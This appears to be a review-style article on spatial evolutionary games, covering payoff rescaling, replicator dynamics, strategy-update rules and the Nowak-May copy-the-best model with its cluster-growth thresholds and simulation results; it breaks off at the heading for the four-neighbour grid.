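# Cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift and stag-hunt games: the Nowak-May model and its extensions

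## The three games, the grid and the rules for changing strategy

Spatial evolutionary games are mathematical models of how cooperation spreads or dies out in a population whose members interact only with their neighbours. Each player occupies a site on a grid and has one of two strategies, cooperate or defect. It plays a game with every neighbour, adds up its earnings, and revises its strategy by a local rule, most often by copying a neighbour who earned more. Repeating these steps many times shows which strategy lasts. Biologists interpret the copying as reproduction, with successful types replacing less successful ones nearby, while economists and sociologists interpret it as imitation.

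Research on spatial games grew rapidly after Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992 that cooperators can persist on a grid in a game that eliminates them in a population without one. Later models changed the payoffs, the copying rule, the timing or the network, often several at once, and some of their conclusions conflict. Comparing them requires a common description of the games, a baseline without a grid, and exact definitions of the rules.

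### Payoffs and the four games

Two players choose at the same time between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). If both cooperate, each receives the reward R. If both defect, each receives the punishment P. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator receives the "sucker's payoff" S and the defector receives the "temptation" T. R is larger than P, so two cooperators do better than two defectors.

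Subtracting P from all four payoffs and then dividing by R − P sets R = 1 and P = 0, which leaves T and S to define the game. A textbook example with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 becomes T = 2, S = −0.5. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, treat each game as a point on a plane, with T from 0 to 2 on one axis and S from −1 to 1 on the other. The lines T = 1 and S = 0 divide the plane into four unit squares, one for each type of game. A player does better by defecting against a cooperator when T > 1, and by defecting against a defector when S < 0.

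Both conditions hold in the prisoner's dilemma (T above 1, S below 0), so defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, recount a version with two burglars in separate cells. The burglars get one year each if both stay silent and two each if both confess, but if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets three. Counting each year as −1 and rescaling gives T = 2 and S = −1, the corner of the square least favourable to cooperation.

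In the snowdrift game (T above 1, S above 0), the best reply is the opposite of the partner's move. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than not get home. If getting home is worth b and the work costs c, then T = b, R = b − c/2, S = b − c and P = 0. With b = 3 and c = 2, dividing the payoffs by R gives T = 1.5 and S = 0.5. If c is greater than b but less than 2b, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Biologists call the snowdrift game hawk-dove, and economists also call it chicken.

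In the stag hunt (T below 1, S below 0), each player does best by matching the partner's choice. Two hunters must work together to bring down a stag, but either can desert to catch a hare alone. Szabó and Fáth's payoffs are 3 each for a shared stag, 0 for the hunter left waiting, 2 for the one who deserted and 1 each if both chase hares. These rescale to T = 0.5 and S = −0.5.

The remaining square, with T below 1 and S above 0, holds the harmony game. For example, two neighbours may each be deciding whether to put a lamp over their own front door. The lamp is worth more to its owner than the electricity costs, and it also lights the other neighbour's steps. Each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma, and the game serves mostly as a check on the other three games.

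Many studies explore only a line through one of these squares, and their findings need not hold elsewhere in the same square. The best-known line is the weak prisoner's dilemma, which Nowak and May used, with S = P = 0 and T above 1. It runs along the border with the snowdrift game. Perc and Szolnoki (2009) point out in *Coevolutionary games* that it is not strictly a prisoner's dilemma, because a cooperator facing a defector loses nothing by cooperating. Another line comes from the simplest model of helping, in which a cooperator gives the partner a benefit b at a cost c to itself. After rescaling, these games all satisfy T + S = 1 and lie well inside the prisoner's dilemma square. The snowdrift story with shared shovelling always gives T + S = 2.

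### What happens without a grid

In a well-mixed population everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns on average f_C = x + (1 − x)S per game and a defector earns f_D = xT. The replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, turns the gap between them into a rate of change:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

The share of cooperators rises while they earn more than defectors and falls while they earn less. Because of the factor x(1 − x), it stops changing once either strategy has disappeared.

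The gap f_C − f_D is a straight line in x. It equals S when cooperators are very rare and 1 − T when almost everyone cooperates. If both ends are negative, as in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators lose ground at every x. If both are positive, as in the harmony game, they always gain. In the other two games the ends have opposite signs, so the line crosses zero at one point, the mixed equilibrium:

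x = S/(S + T − 1)

In the snowdrift game with T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, the formula gives an equilibrium at x = 0.5/1 = 0.5. At any x, a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's is 0.5 − x. When 20% of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 0.6 and a defector 0.3, so cooperation grows. When 80% cooperates, a cooperator earns 0.9 and a defector 1.2, so cooperation shrinks. The population therefore settles at half cooperators from either side.

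The stag hunt with T = 0.5 and S = −0.5 has its equilibrium at the same place, since −0.5/−1 = 0.5, but the gap is now x − 0.5. When 40% of players cooperate, a cooperator earns 0.1 and a defector earns 0.2. When 60% cooperate, a cooperator earns 0.4 and a defector earns 0.3. Any departure from one half therefore grows, so the equilibrium is a tipping point.

| Game | T | S | Long-run outcome in a well-mixed population |
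|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | above 1 | below 0 | All defect |
| Snowdrift game | above 1 | above 0 | Both strategies coexist, with a share S/(S + T − 1) of cooperators |
| Stag hunt | below 1 | below 0 | All cooperate if the starting share exceeds S/(S + T − 1); all defect if it falls short |
| Harmony game | below 1 | above 0 | All cooperate |

These outcomes assume that both strategies are present at the start. The weak prisoner's dilemma also ends in full defection, but more slowly, because the payoff gap between defectors and cooperators shrinks towards zero as cooperators become rare.

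Roca and colleagues summarise each game with a single number, the final share of cooperators averaged over its whole square. For a population that starts half and half, the replicator equation gives an average of 0 for the prisoner's dilemma, 1 for harmony and one half for both snowdrift and stag hunt. In the snowdrift game, populations end up mixed, with the share of cooperators depending on T and S. In the stag hunt, half the square (where T − S is below 1) ends in full cooperation and the other half in full defection.

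Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, list four assumptions behind the equation: the population is infinite, individuals meet at random or play everyone, no mutations occur, and strategies change in proportion to payoff differences. A grid violates the second assumption, and many copying rules also violate the fourth. When both are violated, a departure from the baseline could come from the grid, the rule or the two together.

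### The grid

*Topological traps in evolutionary games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) uses a typical arrangement in which 10,000 players occupy a 100 by 100 grid, and each starts as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability. Opposite edges of the grid join, so every player has the same number of neighbours.

On a four-neighbour grid (the "von Neumann neighbourhood"), each player plays against those on the sites that share an edge with its own. An eight-neighbour grid (the "Moore neighbourhood") adds the four diagonal sites. Each player then plays more games, and many of its neighbours are also neighbours of each other, whereas none are on the four-neighbour grid. The clustering coefficient measures this property.

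A player's score is the sum of its payoffs against all its neighbours. If n of its k neighbours cooperate, a cooperator scores n + (k − n)S and a defector scores nT. These scores are k times the well-mixed payoffs, with the local share of cooperators, n/k, replacing the population-wide share, x. Because adjacent players can have quite different local shares, a cooperator can outscore a neighbouring defector even in a prisoner's dilemma.

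In some models, such as the one in Szabó and Tőke's *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, each player also plays once against itself. On their four-neighbour grid, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators scores 5 instead of 4, while a defector surrounded by cooperators still scores 4T because P = 0. Self-interaction therefore helps cooperators, so thresholds from models with and without it are not interchangeable.

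Models also differ in when players revise their strategies. In synchronous updating, all players revise at the same moment, which suits organisms with distinct generations. In asynchronous updating, players revise one at a time in random order, and researchers usually define a time step as an average of one revision per player.

### Rules for changing strategy

Write π_i for the score of the player who is revising and π_j for the score of a neighbour.

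Under the copy-the-best rule, also called unconditional imitation, each player adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. Segovia-Martin's version requires the neighbour's score to be strictly higher, so a player that ties for the best score keeps its strategy. The rule involves no chance, so with synchronous updating the starting pattern determines every later pattern.

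Under proportional imitation, or the replicator rule, the player picks one neighbour at random and compares scores:

probability of copying j = (π_j − π_i)/Φ if π_j is larger than π_i, and 0 otherwise

Here Φ = k[max(1, T) − min(0, S)] is the largest possible difference between two scores, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. In a large well-mixed population, this rule reproduces the replicator equation except for the speed of change, so it is the best choice for isolating the effect of a grid.

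The Fermi rule takes its name from a formula in statistical physics. The player again picks a random neighbour, but now copies it with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(π_j − π_i)/K))

When the scores are equal, the probability of copying the neighbour is one half. It approaches 1 as the neighbour's advantage grows and 0 as the neighbour falls behind. The smaller the noise K, the sharper this change. Szabó and Tőke included K to allow for "irrational choices". In the limit as K approaches zero, players always copy a better scorer and never a worse one, though the neighbour they compare themselves with is still chosen at random. When K is very large, the probability stays close to one half and scores have little effect. Some papers write β for 1/K and call it the intensity of selection.

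A Moran-type rule borrows from a standard model of reproduction in biology, in which fitter individuals are more likely to leave offspring. The player considers itself and all its neighbours together, and takes the strategy of one of them with a chance proportional to score:

probability of taking j's strategy = (π_j − Ψ)/(sum of (π_m − Ψ) over the player and all its neighbours)

The constant Ψ = k·min(0, S) is the lowest score anyone could have. Subtracting it prevents negative probabilities when S is below 0.

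Under the best-response rule, a player works out whether cooperating or defecting would give the higher payoff against its neighbours' current strategies, and switches if necessary, rather than copying a neighbour. In simulations, players often update this way only with some probability at each step. They must know the payoffs, not just see who is doing well. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule leads straight to defection because defecting is the best reply to any neighbourhood. Best response can also bring back a strategy that has vanished, which is impossible under pure copying, where a population of only cooperators or only defectors never changes.

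The same neighbourhood can lead to very different decisions under different rules for changing strategy. Suppose a cooperator on a four-neighbour grid plays the snowdrift game with T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, and has one cooperating and three defecting neighbours. It scores 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The neighbours' scores depend on their own neighbours. In this example, the cooperating neighbour scores 3.5 and the three defectors score 4.5, 3 and 1.5.

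| Rule | Chance that the player becomes a defector | Can it copy a worse scorer? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-the-best | 1 | No |
| Proportional imitation | 0.10 | No |
| Fermi, with K = 0.5 | 0.46 | Yes |
| Moran-type | 0.60 | Yes |
| Best response | 0 | It copies no one |

Under copy-the-best, the player copies the defector that scored 4.5. Under proportional imitation, the player may copy either of the two defectors that scored more than 2.5, but only with modest probability. Even the defector that scored 1.5 may be copied, with a probability of about 3% under the Fermi rule and 10% under the Moran-type rule. Under best response, the player keeps cooperating, because defecting against one cooperator and three defectors would score only 1.5. A player who copies the highest-scoring defector does not gain the three cooperating neighbours that made its score of 4.5 possible.

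Setting R = 1 and P = 0 does not affect the results under copy-the-best, proportional imitation or best response, provided that everyone has the same number of neighbours. It can affect them under the Fermi and Moran-type rules. Doubling every payoff under the Fermi rule has the same effect as halving K, so a value of K means little without the payoff scale. Adding a constant to every payoff under a Moran-type rule brings the copying probabilities closer together.

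### How to read a phase diagram

Much of the evidence on spatial games comes as phase diagrams, which map the long-run state for each combination of parameter values. The state may be all cooperators, all defectors, lasting coexistence or, in some deterministic models, chaos. One common kind of diagram uses the payoff plane. Roca and colleagues (2008) sampled the plane in steps of 0.05, ran 100 simulations at each point and shaded the point by the average final share of cooperators. On this kind of map, a well-mixed population produces one solid square for harmony, another for the prisoner's dilemma, gradual shading across the snowdrift square and a sharp diagonal border through the stag hunt. The effect of a grid appears as a shift in those borders or shades. Aydogmus (2026), in *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, uses the same plane but marks whether small disturbances die out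 or spread, so a border on that map does not necessarily separate more cooperation from less.

Another kind of phase diagram keeps S fixed and plots temptation T against noise K. In *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki raise T in small steps at each of several values of K, record where cooperators die out, and join these points into a curve. Cooperators survive below the curve, and only defectors remain above it. For a well-mixed population under the Fermi rule, the curve is a flat line at T = 1, because cooperators disappear at every K as soon as defecting earns more. The height of a grid's curve above that line measures how much more temptation cooperators can withstand on the grid.

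Such maps depend on the simulations' starting conditions and length. Where the outcome depends on the starting share of cooperators, as in the well-mixed stag hunt, each map holds for only one starting share. Roca and colleagues criticise an influential 2002 survey by Christoph Hauert for stopping after 48 steps on a grid of 51 by 51 players, because populations of about that size needed well over 1,000 steps to settle in their own tests. They ran 10,000 steps and, where neither strategy had taken over, averaged the share of cooperators over the last tenth of the run.

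## The Nowak-May model: copying the best-scoring neighbour

Before 1992, the usual explanation for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was that the same players meet repeatedly and remember what happened. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had run two computer tournaments in which programs played each other many times. Tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then repeats the other player's last move, won both.

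Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, also placed four copies of each of the 63 programs from the second tournament at random on a grid of 252 territories. Each program played its four neighbours, and if any neighbour scored higher, the territory switched to the program of the highest-scoring one. In each of ten runs, the switching stopped after 11 to 24 generations. By then the only programs left were "nice" ones, which never defect first, so all of them were cooperating.

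Tit for tat grew from four copies to an average of 17. A program by Rudy Nydegger, which finished only 31st in the tournament, grew to an average of 40. It did exceptionally well against five of the 24 programs that were not nice, and its neighbours then copied it. When players copy their best neighbour, a strategy, including defection, can spread through a few outstanding scores even if its average is mediocre.

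Axelrod's successful programs all responded to what their partners did. He thought cooperation required players to recognise past partners and remember their history together. He argued that a small cluster of cooperators could gain a foothold among defectors if they discriminated between partners who returned cooperation and partners who did not. Epstein, in *Zones of Cooperation in Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes a similar assumption in the wider field, that cooperation needs either repeated play with memory or "tags" that let cooperators and defectors tell each other apart. Nowak and May kept the clusters and the copying rule, but their players do not discriminate between partners.

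### The rules

Nowak and May presented the model in "Evolutionary games and spatial chaos" (*Nature*, 1992) and "The spatial dilemmas of evolution" (1993). May summarised it in *Necessity and Chance*, the outline of a lecture he gave in January 1994. In each generation, every player plays the weak prisoner's dilemma once with each of its eight neighbours and once with itself. All players then update their strategies simultaneously under the copy-the-best rule.

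Since S and P are both 0, T is the only parameter. May reports that a small positive P makes no qualitative difference. According to Szabó and Fáth, Nowak and May found the same qualitative behaviour when cooperators lose a little by meeting a defector.

The oddest rule is that each player also plays against itself. May considers this reasonable if each player is an organised group occupying a territory. *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games* (Kolotev, Malyutin and colleagues, 2017) adds that the self-game can then represent what happens inside the group. The justification is weaker if the players are single animals. Leaving out self-interaction changes the thresholds but not the model's general behaviour.

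Nowak and May tried grids from 20 by 20 upwards, with many starting proportions. In the versions that May illustrates, the edges do not join, so a player on a side has five neighbours and one in a corner has three. He reports similar results with joined edges. A textbook chapter, *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reproduces the 1992 simulations with T = 1.85 and a random start of 90% cooperators, and gives the original grid as 200 by 200. The chapter adds a rule that breaks ties for the best score at random. This never affects the outcome at T = 1.85, because a cooperator and a defector cannot tie for the best score.

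With these payoffs, a cooperator's score is the number of cooperators in the 3 by 3 square centred on it, including itself, so it lies between 1 and 9. A defector scores T for each cooperating neighbour. The next strategy at a site depends on the scores of nine players, and those scores depend on the strategies at 25 sites. A table of the rule would have 2^25 entries, or about 34 million, one for each possible arrangement of strategies on those sites.

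### A lone defector among cooperators

Suppose that everyone cooperates except one player in the middle of a large grid, and that T = 1.85. The defector has eight cooperating neighbours and scores 8 × 1.85 = 14.8. Each of those neighbours has lost one cooperating partner and scores 8. Cooperators farther away score 9.

The defector's eight neighbours each score 8 and switch to defection because the defector's 14.8 is the best score in their neighbourhoods. The defector also has the best score in its own neighbourhood, so it does not change. A cooperator two sites away has no defector among its neighbours, and the best score among them is another cooperator's 9, so it continues to cooperate. After one generation the defectors form a 3 by 3 block. The same block would form at any T above 9/8, since the defector's 8T only has to exceed the 9 scored by cooperators two sites away.

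Growth also reduces the defectors' scores. The defector in the centre now has no cooperating neighbours and scores 0. Those in the middle of each side have three and score 5.55, and those at the corners have five and score 9.25, just above the best-placed cooperators' 9. Every cooperator touching the block also touches one of its corners, so all 16 switch to defection and the block becomes 5 by 5.

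In the third generation, the sides are long enough for their middles to lie out of reach of the corners. The outcome then varies along the edge of the block:

| Player | Cooperators counted | Score | Best score among itself and its neighbours | Next strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector at a corner of the block | 5 | 9.25 | 9.25, its own | Defect |
| Defector in the middle of a side | 3 | 5.55 | 6, a cooperator's | Cooperate |
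| Cooperator diagonally outside a corner | 8 | 8 | 9.25, a defector's | Defect |
| Cooperator facing the middle of a side | 6 | 6 | 9, a cooperator's | Cooperate |

Five cooperators at each corner become defectors, and the defector in the middle of each side becomes a cooperator. The number of defectors rises from 25 to 41, and they now form a 7 by 7 square with a notch two sites deep in each side. The defectors on either side of a notch have five cooperating neighbours each, as the corner defectors do, and their score of 9.25 is again the highest nearby. In the next generation the notches close, and the defectors form a solid 9 by 9 block.

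### Why both strategies can advance

The same counting gives the thresholds for larger blocks. Along a long straight border between cooperators and defectors, each border cooperator plays five cooperating neighbours and itself, so it scores 6. Each border defector has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3T. The cooperators one row back score 9, and the defectors one row back score 0.

A defector on a straight border switches if the bordering cooperators' score of 6 exceeds its own score of 3T, so T must be below 2. A cooperator on the border switches only if 3T exceeds 9, the score of the cooperators behind it, so T must be above 3. The border therefore moves one site per generation into the defectors' territory when T is below 2 and stays where it is when T is between 2 and 3.

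A defector at the corner of a block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5T. The cooperators around it have neighbours that score 9, so they switch to defection if 5T is more than 9. Defector blocks therefore grow at their corners when T is above 1.8.

Cooperators need a block of at least four to start growing. A lone cooperator scores 1, from the game against itself, and disappears in one generation because each defector next to it scores T. In a 2 by 2 block, each cooperator scores 4 and the defectors around it score at most 2T. If T is below 2, all 12 surrounding defectors become cooperators, and the block grows to 4 by 4, then 6 by 6, and so on. Cooperators at a corner have fewer cooperating neighbours than those along a side, but the defectors outside that corner have even fewer.

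| Temptation T | Large blocks of defectors | Blocks of cooperators, 2 by 2 or larger |
|---|---|---|
| 9/8 to 1.8 | Shrink | Grow |
| 1.8 to 2 | Grow at the corners, erode along the sides | Grow |
| 2 to 3 | Grow at the corners | Do not grow |

When the temptation payoff b is between 1.8 and 2, cooperators advance along straight borders and defectors advance from corners. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, calls this the "corner-and-line condition" and attributes the changing patterns to it. A growing block of defectors loses ground along its sides, but the notches that form there create new corners from which defectors can spread.

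When two blocks of cooperators close in on a straight strip of defectors, the strip's width can decide whether the defectors disappear or spread. At T = 1.85, each defector in a strip two sites wide scores 5.55, while the cooperators beside it score 6, so the whole strip vanishes in the next generation. In a strip one site wide, each defector has six cooperating neighbours and scores 11.1, more than any cooperator can earn, so the strip widens to three. A perfectly straight strip would then alternate between widths of one and three, but most strips have bends and ends, where the numbers of cooperating neighbours differ. This sensitivity to a single site helps to explain why the pattern is so hard to predict.

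The exact value of T within this range does not matter. A cooperator's score is a whole number up to 9, and a defector's is T times a whole number up to 8, so no comparison between them changes its result while T is between 1.8 and 2. The same starting pattern therefore produces the same history at T = 1.81 and at T = 1.99. As T increases, the model's behaviour changes abruptly at certain thresholds and stays the same between them.

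### The long-run share of cooperators

When T is between 1.8 and 2, blocks of both strategies keep expanding, colliding and breaking up, but the share of cooperators is much steadier. May reports that it fluctuates around 0.318 for almost all starting proportions and arrangements. In a well-mixed population, the same payoffs would eliminate cooperators.

Later simulations gave similar results. Kolotev and colleagues ran the model on grids of up to 100 by 100 with joined edges, using 25 random starts for each value of T. They discarded the first 1,000 generations of each run and averaged over up to 20,000 more. For T from about 1.65 to just below 1.8, the average share of cooperators was roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Above 1.8 it dropped to about 0.3, close to Nowak and May's figure. Individual runs varied around that average, but less on larger grids. Alfaro and Sanjuán (2023), in *Hamming distance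 as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games*, used a 999 by 999 grid and found chaotic behaviour only for T between 1.8 and 2, with defectors taking over above 2.

So cooperators do considerably better just below the famous range of 1.8 to 2 than inside it. Kolotev and colleagues describe the patterns just below it as fairly static webs of cooperators that span the whole grid. Inside the range, by contrast, the patterns change constantly and the share of cooperators hardly depends on the starting arrangement.

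Nowak and May also offered a formula for that share, 12 ln 2 − 8, or about 0.3178. They based it on how a single defector spreads through an infinite grid of cooperators. After t generations, the defectors' outline fits in a square 2t + 1 sites wide. When t is a power of 2, the outline is a closed square, as in the 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 9 by 9 blocks above. Between these generations, the corners grow outwards and the sides erode.

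May estimates the number of cooperators i generations after a closed square, where t is the generation in which that square formed. By then the corners have moved outwards by i sites and the sides have receded by i. This leaves a band of cooperators 2i sites deep along each of the four sides. Defectors spreading from the corners shorten each band by one site at either end per generation, so its length is 2t + 1 − 2i. The enclosing square is now 2t + 1 + 2i sites wide, and the share of cooperators inside it is roughly

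4 × 2i × (2t + 1 − 2i) / (2t + 1 + 2i)²

For a very large square, the single sites can be ignored. Writing s for i/t, the fraction of the way to the next closed square, reduces the expression to 4s(1 − s)/(1 + s)². It is 0 at s = 0, reaches one half a third of the way along and returns to 0 at s = 1. Its average over the whole interval is

4 ∫₀¹ s(1 − s)/(1 + s)² ds = 4(3 ln 2 − 2) = 12 ln 2 − 8

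The argument is an approximation, and May calls it "crude". It treats everything outside the four bands as solid defectors, although the real pattern contains many smaller clusters of cooperators. It is also inaccurate for small squares. One generation after the 5 by 5 block, it gives 24 cooperators, whereas the count by hand gave 8. For larger solid blocks, the first-generation error is still 16 sites, which becomes negligible relative to the block as the block grows.

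According to May, the formula matches the simulated growth of a single defector much better than he and Nowak had expected. It also matches the irregular patterns that develop from random starts, which have no closed squares or four-sided symmetry. May writes that they do not know why. The figure of about 0.318 therefore comes from simulation, and the expression 12 ln 2 − 8 is an estimate that happens to agree with it.

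### Patterns grown from one defector

The best-known pictures from this work show the pattern that grows from a single defector on a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators. The defector starts in the exact centre, and the rules are deterministic and the same in every direction, so the pattern always keeps the symmetry of a square. May compares the results to lace doilies, rose windows and Persian carpets. The pattern reaches the edge of the grid in generation 49, and from then on the edges affect it too. The picture that May reproduces shows generation 200.

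Such a sequence cannot produce new patterns for ever. Nowak points out that a finite grid has a finite number of possible states, so a model without chance must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself, or stop changing. Irregular starts also lead to repetition, but he notes that this could take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

Nowak and May called the growing patterns "dynamic fractals", a fractal being a shape with similar structure at many scales. Alfaro and Sanjuán dispute the label. They argue that a 99 by 99 picture can look fractal, but that at 999 by 999 the clusters are all of similar size. They also measured the box-counting dimension of the boundary between cooperators and defectors, which describes how quickly the number of boxes needed to cover the boundary rises as the boxes get smaller. They obtained 2, the dimension of a filled area, rather than the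 1 of an ordinary curve.

Kolotev and colleagues found that the dimension of the boundaries that form after random starts approached 2 as the grid grew, reaching 1.957 on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. Their measurement agrees with Alfaro and Sanjuán's, but they still call the boundary a "random fractal". A dimension of 2 means that the total length of the boundary grows in proportion to the area of the grid, as one would expect if clusters of a typical size filled the grid. This supports Alfaro and Sanjuán's reading for large, well-developed patterns. It has less bearing on the early growth of a lone defector, where the outline does return to a square at each doubling.

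The symmetrical patterns are also fragile. Jack and Brockmann, who built an interactive version of the model, found no payoffs that produced them on a hexagonal grid. May states that they cannot arise if players are placed irregularly, if chance affects who wins a site, or if players update their strategies at different times. He says they have "no direct biological significance", though they may help in understanding the game mathematically.

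### What Nowak and May concluded about memory and territory

The biological conclusion rests on the irregular patterns, in which both strategies persist indefinitely. May writes that almost all earlier work on the prisoner's dilemma assumed players who remember past encounters, expect to meet again and therefore use elaborate strategies. Few real organisms satisfy those conditions. The players on the grid have no memory, cannot recognise a defector and never adjust their behaviour to a particular partner. For both strategies to persist, players need only interact with their immediate neighbours and lose their territory to whichever of those neighbours does best.

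Memory did make a large difference to the outcome, however. Players on Axelrod's grid also played their neighbours and copied the best-scoring one, and they all ended up cooperating. His surviving programs could retaliate against a defector, whereas Nowak and May's cooperators are protected only by having other cooperators as neighbours. In Nowak and May's model, about two thirds of the players defect at any given time when T is between 1.8 and 2.

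May suggests that spatial structure "may often be crucial" for the evolution of cooperation among molecules, cells or organisms. The simulations show that such structure can be sufficient under these rules, but they include no data on real populations. May also reports that cooperators and defectors continued to coexist over a broad range of T when he and Nowak relaxed the rules by scattering the players irregularly, letting lower scorers sometimes win a site and, in reply to an objection from Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance, updating sites at different times.

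## Which clusters survive and when the grid is chaotic

In Nowak and May's model, each player also plays against itself, but many later models drop this game. If S and P stay at 0, dropping it lowers every cooperator's score by one point and leaves defectors' scores unchanged, so the range in which both strategies can advance moves from 1.8–2 down to 1.6–1.67. A few small shapes are enough to derive these thresholds and explain most of the long-run patterns.

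### Small blocks on the eight-neighbour grid

In a 3 by 3 block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, the cooperator in the centre scores 8, those in the middle of each side score 5, and those at the corners score 3. The highest-scoring defectors face the middle of a side, where they touch three cooperators and score 3T.

When T is below 5/3, the 5 scored by the side cooperators is more than 3T, so nearby defectors switch and the block grows. Between 5/3 and 8/3, the block doesn't change. No defectors switch, and no cooperators do either, because all eight outer members of the block touch the centre, which scores 8, more than 3T. Above 8/3, the outer eight defect, and the lone cooperator left in the centre defects one generation later.

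A 2 by 2 block is less robust. Each member scores 3 and the best defectors outside score 2T, so the block grows when T is below 3/2 and vanishes when T is above it. A 3 by 3 block grows into a full 5 by 5 square when T is below 3/2. When T is between 3/2 and 5/3, the four corners of that square remain defectors, so the block grows from nine cooperators to 21.

Nowak gives the matching results for a 3 by 3 block of defectors among cooperators:

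| Temptation T | 2 by 2 block of cooperators | 3 by 3 block of cooperators | 3 by 3 block of defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6/5 | Grows | Grows | Shrinks to one defector, then regrows |
| 6/5 to 7/5 | Grows | Grows | Shrinks to a cross of five, then to one, then regrows |
| 7/5 to 3/2 | Grows | Grows | Stands still |
| 3/2 to 8/5 | Vanishes | Grows, except at its corners | Stands still |
| 8/5 to 5/3 | Vanishes | Grows, except at its corners | Grows |
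| 5/3 to 8/3 | Vanishes | Stands still | Grows |

Both strategies can expand from a 3 by 3 block only when T is between 8/5 and 5/3. In this range, Nowak found constantly changing patterns with about 30% cooperators from most starting arrangements. Outside it, the final share of cooperators depends strongly on the starting arrangement. He also found a cluster of ten cooperators, which he calls a "walker", that moves through a field of defectors when T is between 3/2 and 5/3. When two walkers collide, they can produce a cluster that spreads across the grid.

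Cooperators dominate when T is below 8/5, but lines of defectors persist between domains of cooperators. A line one site wide stays unchanged if T is below 4/3, because its defectors' score of 6T is then less than the 8 scored by cooperators one row back from the border. Above 4/3 the line alternates between widths of one and three, like the straight strips in the original model. Nowak's simulations show static lines at T = 1.10 and pulsating ones at T = 1.35.

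The results at exactly T = 1.4 differ from those on either side. Segovia-Martin found an average share of cooperators of 0.82 there, compared with 0.87 at T = 1.35 and 0.88 at T = 1.45. Roca and colleagues plotted extra points at 1.3999 and 1.4001, which show that the odd value occurs only at 1.4 itself. At this T, a defector with five cooperating neighbours scores 5T = 7, the same as a cooperator with seven. If the two are neighbours and nobody nearby scores more, the defector switches when T is just below 1.4 and the cooperator switches when T is just above it. At exactly 1.4 both keep their strategies, so the grid evolves differently than at any other value of T. Ties also occur at other thresholds, including T = 1.6, where 5T = 8.

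### The collapse of cooperation near T = 5/3

Segovia-Martin ran 1,000 simulations of 100 time steps at each of 24 values of T from 1 to 2, and counted which shapes survived. For comparison, he repeated the simulations on a random regular graph, where every player also has eight neighbours but the links are random. Two neighbours of the same player are rarely neighbours of each other on such a network, so compact blocks cannot form.

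| Temptation T | Final share of cooperators, grid | Final share, random regular graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 1.45 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 1.55 | 0.88 | 0.003 |
| 1.60 | 0.43 | 0.002 |
| 1.65 | 0.21 | 0.003 |
| 1.67 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| 1.80 | 0.00005 | 0.004 |

Above T = 5/3, every stable cluster on the grid was a solid rectangle of at least 3 by 3 sites. At T = 1.67, 77% of them were 3 by 3 and 19% were 3 by 4. The average share of cooperators, 0.0002, amounts to about two per grid, or one surviving block in every four or five runs. At T = 1.80, one block survived in every 20 runs.

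On the random graph, most surviving clusters at high T were "stars". The most common type consisted of one cooperator, the hub, and its eight neighbours. Another had two linked hubs and their 14 other neighbours. A hub scores 8 and each of its outer neighbours scores 1. A defector whose only cooperating neighbour is one of those outer cooperators scores T. The outer cooperator keeps its strategy because the hub's 8 is more than T, and the defector keeps its own because T is more than the outer cooperator's 1. An isolated star therefore stays the same size until T reaches 8.

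A 3 by 3 block and a nine-player star both consist of one cooperator and all its neighbours. On the grid, those neighbours also play each other, which raises the side players' scores from 1 to 5 and lets the block expand until T reaches 5/3.

Segovia-Martin calls the collapse on the grid "kinetic", meaning that clusters fail to form and fill out, although the toughest ones remain viable. The 3 by 3 block can still grow at T = 1.65, because the payoff of 5 to a cooperator in the middle of its edge just exceeds the 3T = 4.95 earned by the defector facing it. But from about T = 1.6 most other shapes stop growing or break up. Stray cooperators add to the damage, because a defector touching both a cluster and a stray cooperator earns enough to erode the cluster, and few seeds survive the first steps.

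The spread of the results supports this account. At T = 1.65 the average share of cooperators was 0.209, with a standard deviation of 0.140 between runs. The figures would be almost the same if cooperators died out in 31% of runs and settled in the rest at 0.30, the long-run share Nowak gives for this range. Some runs probably lost every seed early, while the others reached the usual chaotic state. Segovia-Martin interprets the dozens of changing clusters at this T as growth that had not finished after 99 steps, but the chaotic state also consists of such clusters. Growth could also have finished by then, since a block that gains one site per generation on each side could cross the grid in about 50 generations.

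The term "kinetic" fits the last drop, from 0.21 to 0.0002, less well. That drop happens exactly where 3T passes 5 and blocks can no longer grow. Segovia-Martin models growth as slowing gradually, at a speed of 5 − 3T, but under copy-the-best nothing changes between thresholds. The published averages are identical at T = 1.65 and 1.66, and again at 1.67, 1.68 and 1.70. The figure of 0.43 at T = 1.60 comes from a tie, so it is not evidence of a smooth decline either.

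### Five regimes on the four-neighbour grid

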